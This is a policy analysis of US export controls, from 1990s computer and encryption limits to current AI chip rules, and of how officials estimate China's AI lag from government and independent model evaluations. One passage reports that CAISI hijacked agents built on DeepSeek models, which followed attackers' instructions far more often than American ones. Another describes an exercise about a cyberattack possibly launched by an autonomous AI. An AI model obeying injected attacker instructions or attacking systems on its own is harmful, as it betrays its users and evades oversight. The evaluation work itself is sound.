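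The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), a rule from the agency that later became BIS, gives the official reasoning for the October 2000 increase. The bureau judged that computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS were so widely available that 28,000 was a "realistic and enforceable control level". By this reasoning, officials based the limit on which exports they could still stop, regardless of what a foreign army might do with a computer just below it.

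A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in the performance limit for computer export controls by reporting on foreign availability, every significant military use of the newly freed computers, and the effect on national security. *Export Controls* (2002), a review of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the administration had looked mainly at availability and had overestimated it. The administration had forecast that ten companies would sell servers of that power in early 2002, but by May only Unisys was making them. Defense officials told the auditors that the administration had based the new limit on the market and on what it believed it could control. Computers at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

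Foreign competition did not force that increase either. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country forum for coordinating dual-use controls, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, so American exporters now faced looser rules than their rivals. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers above 85,000 MTOPS to China, Russia or India in 2001. The State Department conceded to GAO that the justification had gaps but maintained that clustering had made the controls ineffective anyway. The Defense Department, however, had concluded in October 2001 that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine.

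Commercial progress explains why a limit of 195 could not last. It does not fully explain the size or timing of the later increases, since in 2002 officials relied on the computer industry's forecast of future progress. Washington had also relaxed its rules in 1996 on the basis of a Stanford University study that, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), lacked the evidence to show that these computers were uncontrollable.

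Good relations with the United States helped a country's position in the tiers but did not determine it. Officials also considered the country's non-proliferation record and the risk that it would pass computers on. In October 2000 South Korea, a treaty ally, was in Tier 2, below Argentina and Brazil. Israel and the United Arab Emirates cooperated with Washington on security but were in Tier 3 with China and Russia.

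### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until the 1970s almost all its users were governments, and the State Department controlled its export as a munition. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) explain how the growth of electronic commerce undermined that policy. Both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, which had an interest in looser rules.

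Officials at first tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength, measured by the length of the key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of guessing the key. A deal in 1992 made it easier to export products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer of the time could break in about a month. But a bank that moves a billion dollars needs encryption as strong as an army does, so any key long enough to protect the bank would also stop officials from reading the army's messages.

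The government then tried other ways to keep access. In 1993 it promoted an encryption system with a built-in way for officials to read messages, but few customers wanted it. In late 1996 it offered to ease exports of 56-bit products for two years for companies that promised to develop systems from which keys could be recovered. It relaxed the rules again in 1998, when, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), exporters could send 56-bit products to any kind of customer, and stronger products to banks, medical bodies and online merchants in selected countries. By then many customers wanted 128-bit products, which cost no more to use.

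In September 1999 the Clinton administration stopped using key length as the main test for encryption exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the new policy allowed encryption of any strength to be exported, after a technical review, to most users outside countries that Washington regarded as supporting terrorism. The detailed rules followed on 14 January 2000.

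Diffie and Landau give several reasons for this retreat:

- The internet created a large civilian demand for encryption, and foreign companies could meet it if American ones could not.
- American companies made more than half their sales abroad and disliked building two versions of a product, so the export limits weakened security inside the United States too.
- Programmers were publishing encryption code freely online, where no single manufacturer could answer for it.
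- A federal appeals court had ruled that the Constitution's protection of free speech covered a researcher's encryption code. The court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place.
- The Defense Department wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, which would contain strong encryption only if companies could also export it.

Industry and privacy groups lobbied for looser encryption controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, and a bill to loosen them passed through five House committees in 1999. By changing the rules itself, the administration also avoided a law that would have reduced its discretion. Al Gore, who announced the change, was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

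Washington partly loosened its controls because of the products' economic value. The new rules freed products that companies sold widely without customising them, but kept tighter control over sales to governments and over equipment for national communication networks, which American intelligence agencies cared about most.

### Controls by performance and by end use

A control can cover everything above a technical limit, or it can depend on who will use the product and for what. American rules often combine the two.

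A performance limit is easy to apply, because an exporter can calculate a computer's speed or read off a key's length, but it only approximates military usefulness. By 2001 three studies had called for Washington to drop MTOPS, its measure of computer speed, partly because it ignored how fast a computer retrieved data from memory and how well its processors were connected. Officials could not simply replace MTOPS, because the 1997 law had written it into the rules. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a new measure based on a particular kind of arithmetic. Critics of such changes objected that a new speed limit would become outdated just as the old one had.

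A limit can also be too high to stop a dangerous use. A 2001 report from the agency that runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapon designers. The licence limit for China was already well above that. If officials had lowered it to 10,000, they would soon have had to require licences for ordinary desktop computers.

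End-use controls are meant to avoid this problem by letting civilian buyers have better products than military buyers can. From 1996 to 2000, civilian buyers in Russia and China could buy faster computers without a licence than military buyers could. The system depended on knowing who the buyer really was and where the machine went. Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, which it installed at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre. After two years of talks, it moved them to a commercial computing centre nearby. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. China returned it that November.

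American inspectors were supposed to check such sales after delivery. China allowed no checks until 1998 and then controlled their timing, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. A House committee under Christopher Cox also concluded that the line between private and state-owned Chinese companies was too blurred for officials to be sure who the real user was.

Officials gave a different reason for ending the separate civilian and military limits in 2000. They had based the two limits on the belief that four-processor machines were easier to obtain and upgrade than eight-processor ones, and said this was no longer true. So the end-use system had rested partly on a judgement about performance.

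Encryption raised similar difficulties after 2000. Officials now had to separate commercial customers from government ones, but many national telephone companies were partly state-owned, so the distinction caused continuing friction.

Today's chip controls combine a performance measure with rules about users and uses, such as the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 remote-access rule. That rule depends mainly on where a customer has its headquarters, so officials do not have to prove that a particular Chinese company works for the military. They want to avoid having to prove this because of a Chinese policy called military-civil fusion.

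### Military-civil fusion and commercial models

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking civilian and military research and industry so that each can use the other's work. The State Department described it in 2020 as a national strategy to give China the world's most technologically advanced military. US officials argue that a Chinese company cannot refuse to help the state, so a chip sold to a civilian laboratory may end up being used by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

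In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not independently verify the records. In October, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that referred to DeepSeek's models.

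In a study published in September 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA had issued in 2023 and 2024. Established state-owned defence groups won the most work, but newer private companies and universities with civilian roots also played a substantial part.

This is good evidence that the Chinese military buys from civilian suppliers and wants to use commercial models, but weaker evidence that the state compels developers to help. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, a military contractor can adapt them without the company's help or knowledge. Public notices also omit classified work and seldom show whether a system performed well. The US military also buys commercial AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

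The argument for treating every frontier model as a military asset is that civilian and military uses overlap. A model that can write software or analyse documents for a company can do the same for an army, without its developer building a separate military version. On this view, officials should restrict the computing power that all such models need, because if they wait for proof of military use, they will act too late.

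One objection is that a military may lack something other than computing power. Simulating a nuclear explosion, for example, also requires data from real tests, which few countries have. The administration made a similar argument in 2001, when it told Congress that fast computers would be of little value to countries without the skill to use them. GAO answered that China and Russia had already shown that skill. The objection is therefore weakest for China, the country that worries Washington most, whose AI developers are plainly skilled as well.

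Critics also say that controls this broad hamper civilian trade and encourage customers to find other suppliers, who then grow stronger. The American computer industry argued that lost sales would leave it with less money for research while its foreign rivals gained, and Nvidia makes a similar case about its chips. The experience with encryption controls supports this argument, because foreign companies and volunteer programmers could supply what American companies could not. The evidence from computer controls is weaker. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 applications to export machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them. These figures show little visible damage to trade, though they leave out customers who never asked to buy.

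The disagreement is more about how easily a restricted buyer can find a substitute than about whether AI has military uses, which both sides can accept. Encryption code could be copied at almost no cost. Powerful computers were harder to replace, and officials could not agree on whether a cluster of weaker machines would be an adequate substitute. Advanced chips are more like those computers because they are physical goods that few companies can make. An open-weight model can be copied, so it is more like encryption code.

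## Judging a foreign programme when nothing marks the threshold

Before officials decide how hard to press a foreign AI programme, they need to know roughly how far it has got. A nuclear test reveals this for a bomb programme, but nothing comparable happens when a company trains a better model. Officials have to estimate the AI programme's progress from incomplete evidence, and people can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence.

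Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. According to CAISI, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, track how widely people use them, and look for security flaws and foreign influence. The Commerce Department therefore both evaluates the Chinese programmes and writes the export controls on them. When CAISI published its first results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

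Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies add evidence that developers don't publish. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers on 8 September 2026 of extracting capabilities from advanced American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

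### What each signal can miss

An estimate of a country's chip stock shows roughly how much AI work the country could do. It leaves out smuggled chips and, unless someone tracks the rental market, chips that the country's companies use abroad. It is also a poor guide to how well those companies use their chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, trained its Kimi K2.5 model with about a tenth of the computing used for OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Epoch labels its computing figure for GPT-5 speculative, but an analyst who counted only chips would probably still have underestimated Moonshot.

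Large data centres are hard to hide because they need land and a lot of power, but an outside observer cannot see whether the chips are training a frontier model or recommending videos. National electricity totals are a worse guide. Many people take it as a sign that China will win that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but in the December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that industry uses almost two-thirds of that power and that electricity cannot replace missing chips.

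Published models give much firmer evidence, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. But testers see only what a developer chose to release. Epoch warns that leading developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, sometimes hold back their best work for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A Chinese laboratory could do the same, and an army has no reason to publish a model it has adapted for its own use.

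Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, make models easy to compare. But developers choose which scores to advertise, and a model may have been trained on published questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

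Intelligence can reveal budgets, plans and unreleased models, which the other signals don't show, but officials can mistake a plan for a result. Qian thinks Americans often read a target in a Chinese policy document as if China had already met it.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how well Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, could attack computer systems. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers two exercises. In the first, ExploitBench, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and has to build a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent across 41 flaws. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that top American models averaged 76.2 per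 cent. The strongest models gained the ability to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

The second exercise simulates an attack on a company network. The model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

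These results were preliminary. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so they compared what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Its overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models' ratings are based on a wider set of tasks. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

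A broader evaluation by CAISI (2026), published on 1 May, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI concluded that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

| Task (benchmark) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
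| Rewriting tools in another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To turn such scores into a time lag, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI fitted these values to all the results, giving each subject equal weight, and compared DeepSeek's ability with the trend for American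 models over time. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds.

Nearly all of the difference comes from hacking, rewriting software and abstract puzzles. DeepSeek was almost level in mathematics. This pattern helps explain why the benchmarks DeepSeek chose put V4 alongside American models only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two were not public, so its figure is harder to dismiss as selective. DeepSeek's written claims were also more modest than its charts. Its technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

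CAISI's chart also showed the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes this, citing an index from the private testing company Artificial Analysis that shows a roughly constant gap. The article adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Lutnick's remarks give some support to that suspicion, but they concern how Commerce presents the results. The disagreement over the trend matters more, because a government that thinks its lead is growing has less reason to act than one that thinks a rival is keeping pace.

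In December 2025 CAISI reported on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 per cent of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. On one mathematics contest it scored 93.1 per cent to GPT-5's 91.8. Few people had adopted it, and in its first month it had a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage.

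The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks. CAISI also tried to hijack software agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow an attacker's instructions. DeepSeek's models also cost more than comparable American ones in that evaluation, but by May 2026 its V4 model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Foreign customers may care more about price than about a few months' lag, so a programme can gain influence even while its models trail American ones.

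### Why the measured gaps differ

In May 2026 Epoch put the gap at four months, half of CAISI's figure, but it was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and looked back for the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly ahead of it. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test data. This rule is generous, and the average lag would be six months if the open model had to have the higher central score. Epoch adds that even six months may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed developers hold some models back.

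AISI's figure covers cyber skills only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matches open models with older closed models that perform about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On the 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also declines to predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed American models made in April 2026.

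The lag can differ in other subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

President Trump gave a much larger figure after a summit with Xi Jinping. "We're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half," he told reporters on 26 September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that some people put it at two years. He cited no measurement, and he was explaining why he didn't want to open American AI to China. If public tests understate the lag by a factor of two, Epoch's stricter six months would become about a year. That argument is loose, because CAISI did use private tests and found eight months. Trump may have had unreleased American models in mind, which public tests can't measure.

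Later estimates are also under a year. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

| Estimate | Period or date | Gap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in CFR | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | DeepSeek V4 and the best models, by its developer's account |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | Leading Chinese and American public models in five subjects |
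| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Open and closed models on many benchmarks |
| AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Open and closed models on cyber tasks |
| Trump, in CBS News | September 2026 | At least 12 months | None stated |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Chinese models and their competitors |

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so readers often treat the open-closed gap as a gap between China and the United States. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* interprets AISI's result this way. One gap can stand in for the other only while the best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed.

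A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. The average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. When the leaders improve quickly, a constant lag in months means a growing difference in what the models can do.

The choice of test matters as much as the method. In November 2026 an Israeli company, A Security, measured how well models found planted flaws in web applications when run inside its own testing system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent, more than any of the five closed models tested, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Finding a planted flaw is a different task from building a full attack on a browser, so the result doesn't contradict ExploitBench. But officials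 looking for evidence of a Chinese lead or an American one could have found either that year.

US officials could also reject restraint at home whether China is close behind or far behind. In July 2026 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, responded to the success of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by arguing that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. In September Trump cited a large American lead as he ruled out "putting on brakes". If officials reject restraint in both cases, the measured gap does not decide the question for them.

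### Looking for a threshold event

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 is the closest equivalent so far to a nuclear test for AI. The model matched similar American ones at lower cost, and the news briefly cut hundreds of billions of dollars from the value of American technology companies. The release convinced many people that a Chinese laboratory could compete.

The policy response was much less clear. No American law penalised the release of a capable model in the way that one penalised India's nuclear tests. BIS had issued its main chip controls on China before R1, so they were not a response to it. The State Department official's accusation about DeepSeek and China's military came five months after R1's release, and CAISI's first evaluation came eight months after. Some public bodies banned their staff from using DeepSeek's products, but these bans did not limit the company's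 computing power.

Several steps one might expect after a threshold event came late or not at all. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and it soon suspended its extension of the Entity List. Trump allowed H200 sales to China, and Chinese companies could rent most kinds of computing abroad until November 2026, 22 months after R1. The new mandate to test Chinese models is easier to connect to the shock of R1 than any lasting new denial of chips.

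R1 was also a weak marker of capability. In CAISI's later tests, it fixed 25.4 per cent of the faults in SWE-Bench Verified. Anthropic's Opus 4, released four months after R1, fixed 66.7 per cent. R1's price and the speed of China's progress alarmed investors, but neither shows that a country has acquired a particular capability.

Governments could instead agree on a threshold in advance. One candidate is the amount of computing a developer uses for training, but Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with far less. It is also getting harder to decide which computing to count. Qian cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that initial training on huge amounts of data took 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and projects that it will take 7 per cent by late 2026. Later training, which builds particular skills, is projected to grow from about 5 per cent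 to 55 over the same period. A threshold based only on initial training would then miss most of the computing used for training.

Benchmark rankings change too quickly to mark the threshold. Kimi K3 reached the top of a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026 and ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's broader index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth on that index as American companies released new models.

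Completing a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company network without human help, seems closer to what governments fear. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack of this kind in only one of ten attempts. Officials would have to decide whether one success is enough, and whether success against an undefended network counts. The word "possess" in the Pressler Amendment gave presidents similar discretion in judging Pakistan's nuclear programme.

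The remaining possible marker of the threshold is a developer's announcement that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people on many different tasks. Developers define AGI differently and can gain money or support by saying they have reached it. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tested how senior officials might handle such a claim.

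### Cabinet-level exercises at RAND

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council. According to RAND, participants play the committee's members, and a simulated National Security Adviser leads the discussion. They consider options from their staffs and recommend a response to the president. Girven, who works on the project, reports that RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. Each session lasts two hours, so the total of more than 1,400 player hours works out to about 13 players per session.

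*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of one scenario. Players first learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company reports that it has passed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and asks for government support. Players have to judge whether China's timetable is realistic and whether the company's claim is right.

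Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy rules to speed up American developers. Some also proposed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed mainly about what would happen if China reached AGI first. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had the same intelligence, so their disagreement came from what they believed about AGI.

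In another of RAND's scenarios, Cyber Surprise, China has already fielded a superior cyber system. Officials would no longer be unsure whether the Chinese programme will succeed, but they would still have to judge how long the advantage will last and whether acting against it is worth the risk.

Even an attack may not reveal who has which capability. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own, so they wanted a way to identify the source quickly.

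These exercises show how people reason under pressure, and RAND doesn't present them as predictions. The players risk nothing by being wrong. The Two Moonshots scenario also gives them an unusually clear warning, with a budget and a deadline, while real officials may see only more chips and slightly better models.

### Whether to wait, deny early or tighten gradually

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases. At first both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is about to reach it, then only one has it, and finally both have it. CNAS concedes that these phases may blur if AGI's arrival is neither a single event nor something outsiders can observe. In that case officials may not know which phase they are in, and a policy designed for the second phase could begin in the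 third.

CNAS also gives reasons not to panic. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, and might sometimes fail. China's commitment to AGI is also unclear. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide the country's AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

This could be a reason to wait. If AGI brings power slowly, a government that waits can learn more without losing much. Washington also gets some advance notice from its own companies, because Chinese models have tended to reach a given level months after American ones. AISI makes the related point that people who protect computer systems can use those months to prepare. But this notice is short, and it disappears if China takes the lead. Waiting is riskiest with open-weight models, since nobody can recall them after release.

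The argument for early denial, as for treating every frontier model as a military asset, is that officials who wait for proof may act too late. Early denial doesn't require a threshold, since it applies to inputs that officials can count. But it also lacks a stopping point. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She infers from their policies that the answer is "the larger, the better". Such a policy can block harmless trade indefinitely, and a new test score is unlikely to change it.

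Gradual tightening is meant to avoid both errors by adjusting controls as evidence arrives. CNAS recommends some of what this would need, including better tracking of inputs and performance thresholds for frontier systems. It also proposes an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI effort. The method is sensible if officials agree beforehand which measurements matter and revise them often. Otherwise they may end up following the market, as happened with computer speeds in the 1990s.

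Uncertainty about the threshold therefore supports some early limits on chips, which are easier to reverse than the release of a model, together with regular reviews. It is a much weaker case for drastic measures such as sabotage, because the evidence could be wrong by many months. Since R1, Washington has tightened some controls and loosened others within the same year rather than following a gradual course, while published estimates have mostly put China between four and nine months behind.

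## Denying China chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States has responded to China's AI programmes mainly by restricting Chinese access to the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them. BIS has tightened the two sets of rules together because China will try to make good chips if it cannot buy them.

The rules cost American companies a lot of money. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and the other places covered by the rules had supplied 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. BIS went ahead anyway, which suggests that from 2022 to 2024 officials thought the risk from China's programmes mattered more than the sales.

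### How the rules measure a chip

BIS doesn't want to stop Chinese customers from buying laptops and phones, so it needs a way to pick out the chips that are suited to training large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) uses two measures. The main one is total processing performance:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

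An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Chipmakers and the rule both count one multiplication and one addition as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Most AI chips run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so they get roughly the same score at either length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits.

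Exporters must use the highest theoretical speed the maker advertises, excluding gains from sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity, twice the speed without it. Exporters therefore use 1,979 and multiply it by 8, the number of bits, to get a TPP of 15,832.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic circuits with modern, three-dimensional transistors. Nvidia (2022) gives the H100's silicon area as 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4.

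The 2023 rule sorts data-centre chips into two groups:

| Group | Limits | Sales to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence needed, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Less powerful | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

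Four Nvidia chips show how the limits work. All the speeds are for 8-bit operations without sparsity.

| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Below every limit |
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Most powerful group |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Most powerful group |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | Up to about 1,716 | At least 21 | Most powerful group |

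Nvidia doesn't publish the B200's area, but says the chip joins two pieces of silicon, each as large as the factory's printing equipment allows. That is about 858 square millimetres per piece. The A100, H100 and B200 all exceed both limits for the most powerful group.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip's TPP is only 32 units below the 2,400 limit. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but with much of the processing power disabled, so its performance density is also low.

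TPP does not measure how fast a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes per second, against 3.35 for the H100. When a model answers users' questions, memory speed is often the limit, so the H20 can compete with the H100 at some of this work, although it is far slower at training. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds, and Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion. The US government later decided to allow H20 sales to China.

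The density limit addresses another evasion, selling many small chips that together match a forbidden one. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but a density of 19.4 would still put it in the most powerful group. Ten equal parts would escape because each would have a TPP just below 1,600. A buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which costs money and slows training.

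Consumer products have begun to reach these limits too, as desktop computers did in the 1990s. The rule exempts chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, scores about 5,300, and Nvidia released a slower version for China. The United States repeatedly raised its limits on computers, but the 2023 and 2024 chip rules kept the 2022 figure of 4,800, so each generation of chips has widened the gap between what China may freely buy and the best chip on sale.

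### Three rounds of rules

The October 2022 rule covered chips that had a score of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. BIS also restricted certain chipmaking tools and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS said it brought the rule in quickly because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts.

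Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. They could do AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and the H100, but Nvidia had cut their connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, then built R1, the model that caused so much alarm in January 2025, on V3. R1's success is therefore weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed, because DeepSeek was using chips that BIS had allowed Nvidia to sell.

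In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed condition, which brought both chips under control, and added the density limits. BIS said it had learned that chips outside the first rule could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones. It also responded to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad by extending the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries. It expected to approve most sales there unless the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

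A Chinese company could also design its own chip and have a factory in Taiwan make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023), issued with the new chip rule, listed 13 organisations, including the Chinese AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and subsidiaries of both.

By 2024 Huawei's AI chips worried US officials more than any other Chinese company's. They depended on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other. Almost every chip for an advanced AI data centre uses HBM, because a processor can only work as fast as data reaches it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States made nearly all HBM.

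In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) then in production exceeded this limit. For example, the H100 gets 3,350 gigabytes per second from five HBM stacks, or 670 from each. Each stack covers a little over 100 square millimetres, so its bandwidth density is about 6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. BIS again based the limit on density so that buyers couldn't avoid it by using a larger number of smaller stacks.

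The memory rule applies only to HBM sold separately. If HBM is packaged with a processor, the need for a licence depends on the processor's TPP and performance density, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China with fast memory. To stop sellers from exploiting this exception, BIS specified that adding a simple control chip to an HBM stack does not make the stack a processor.

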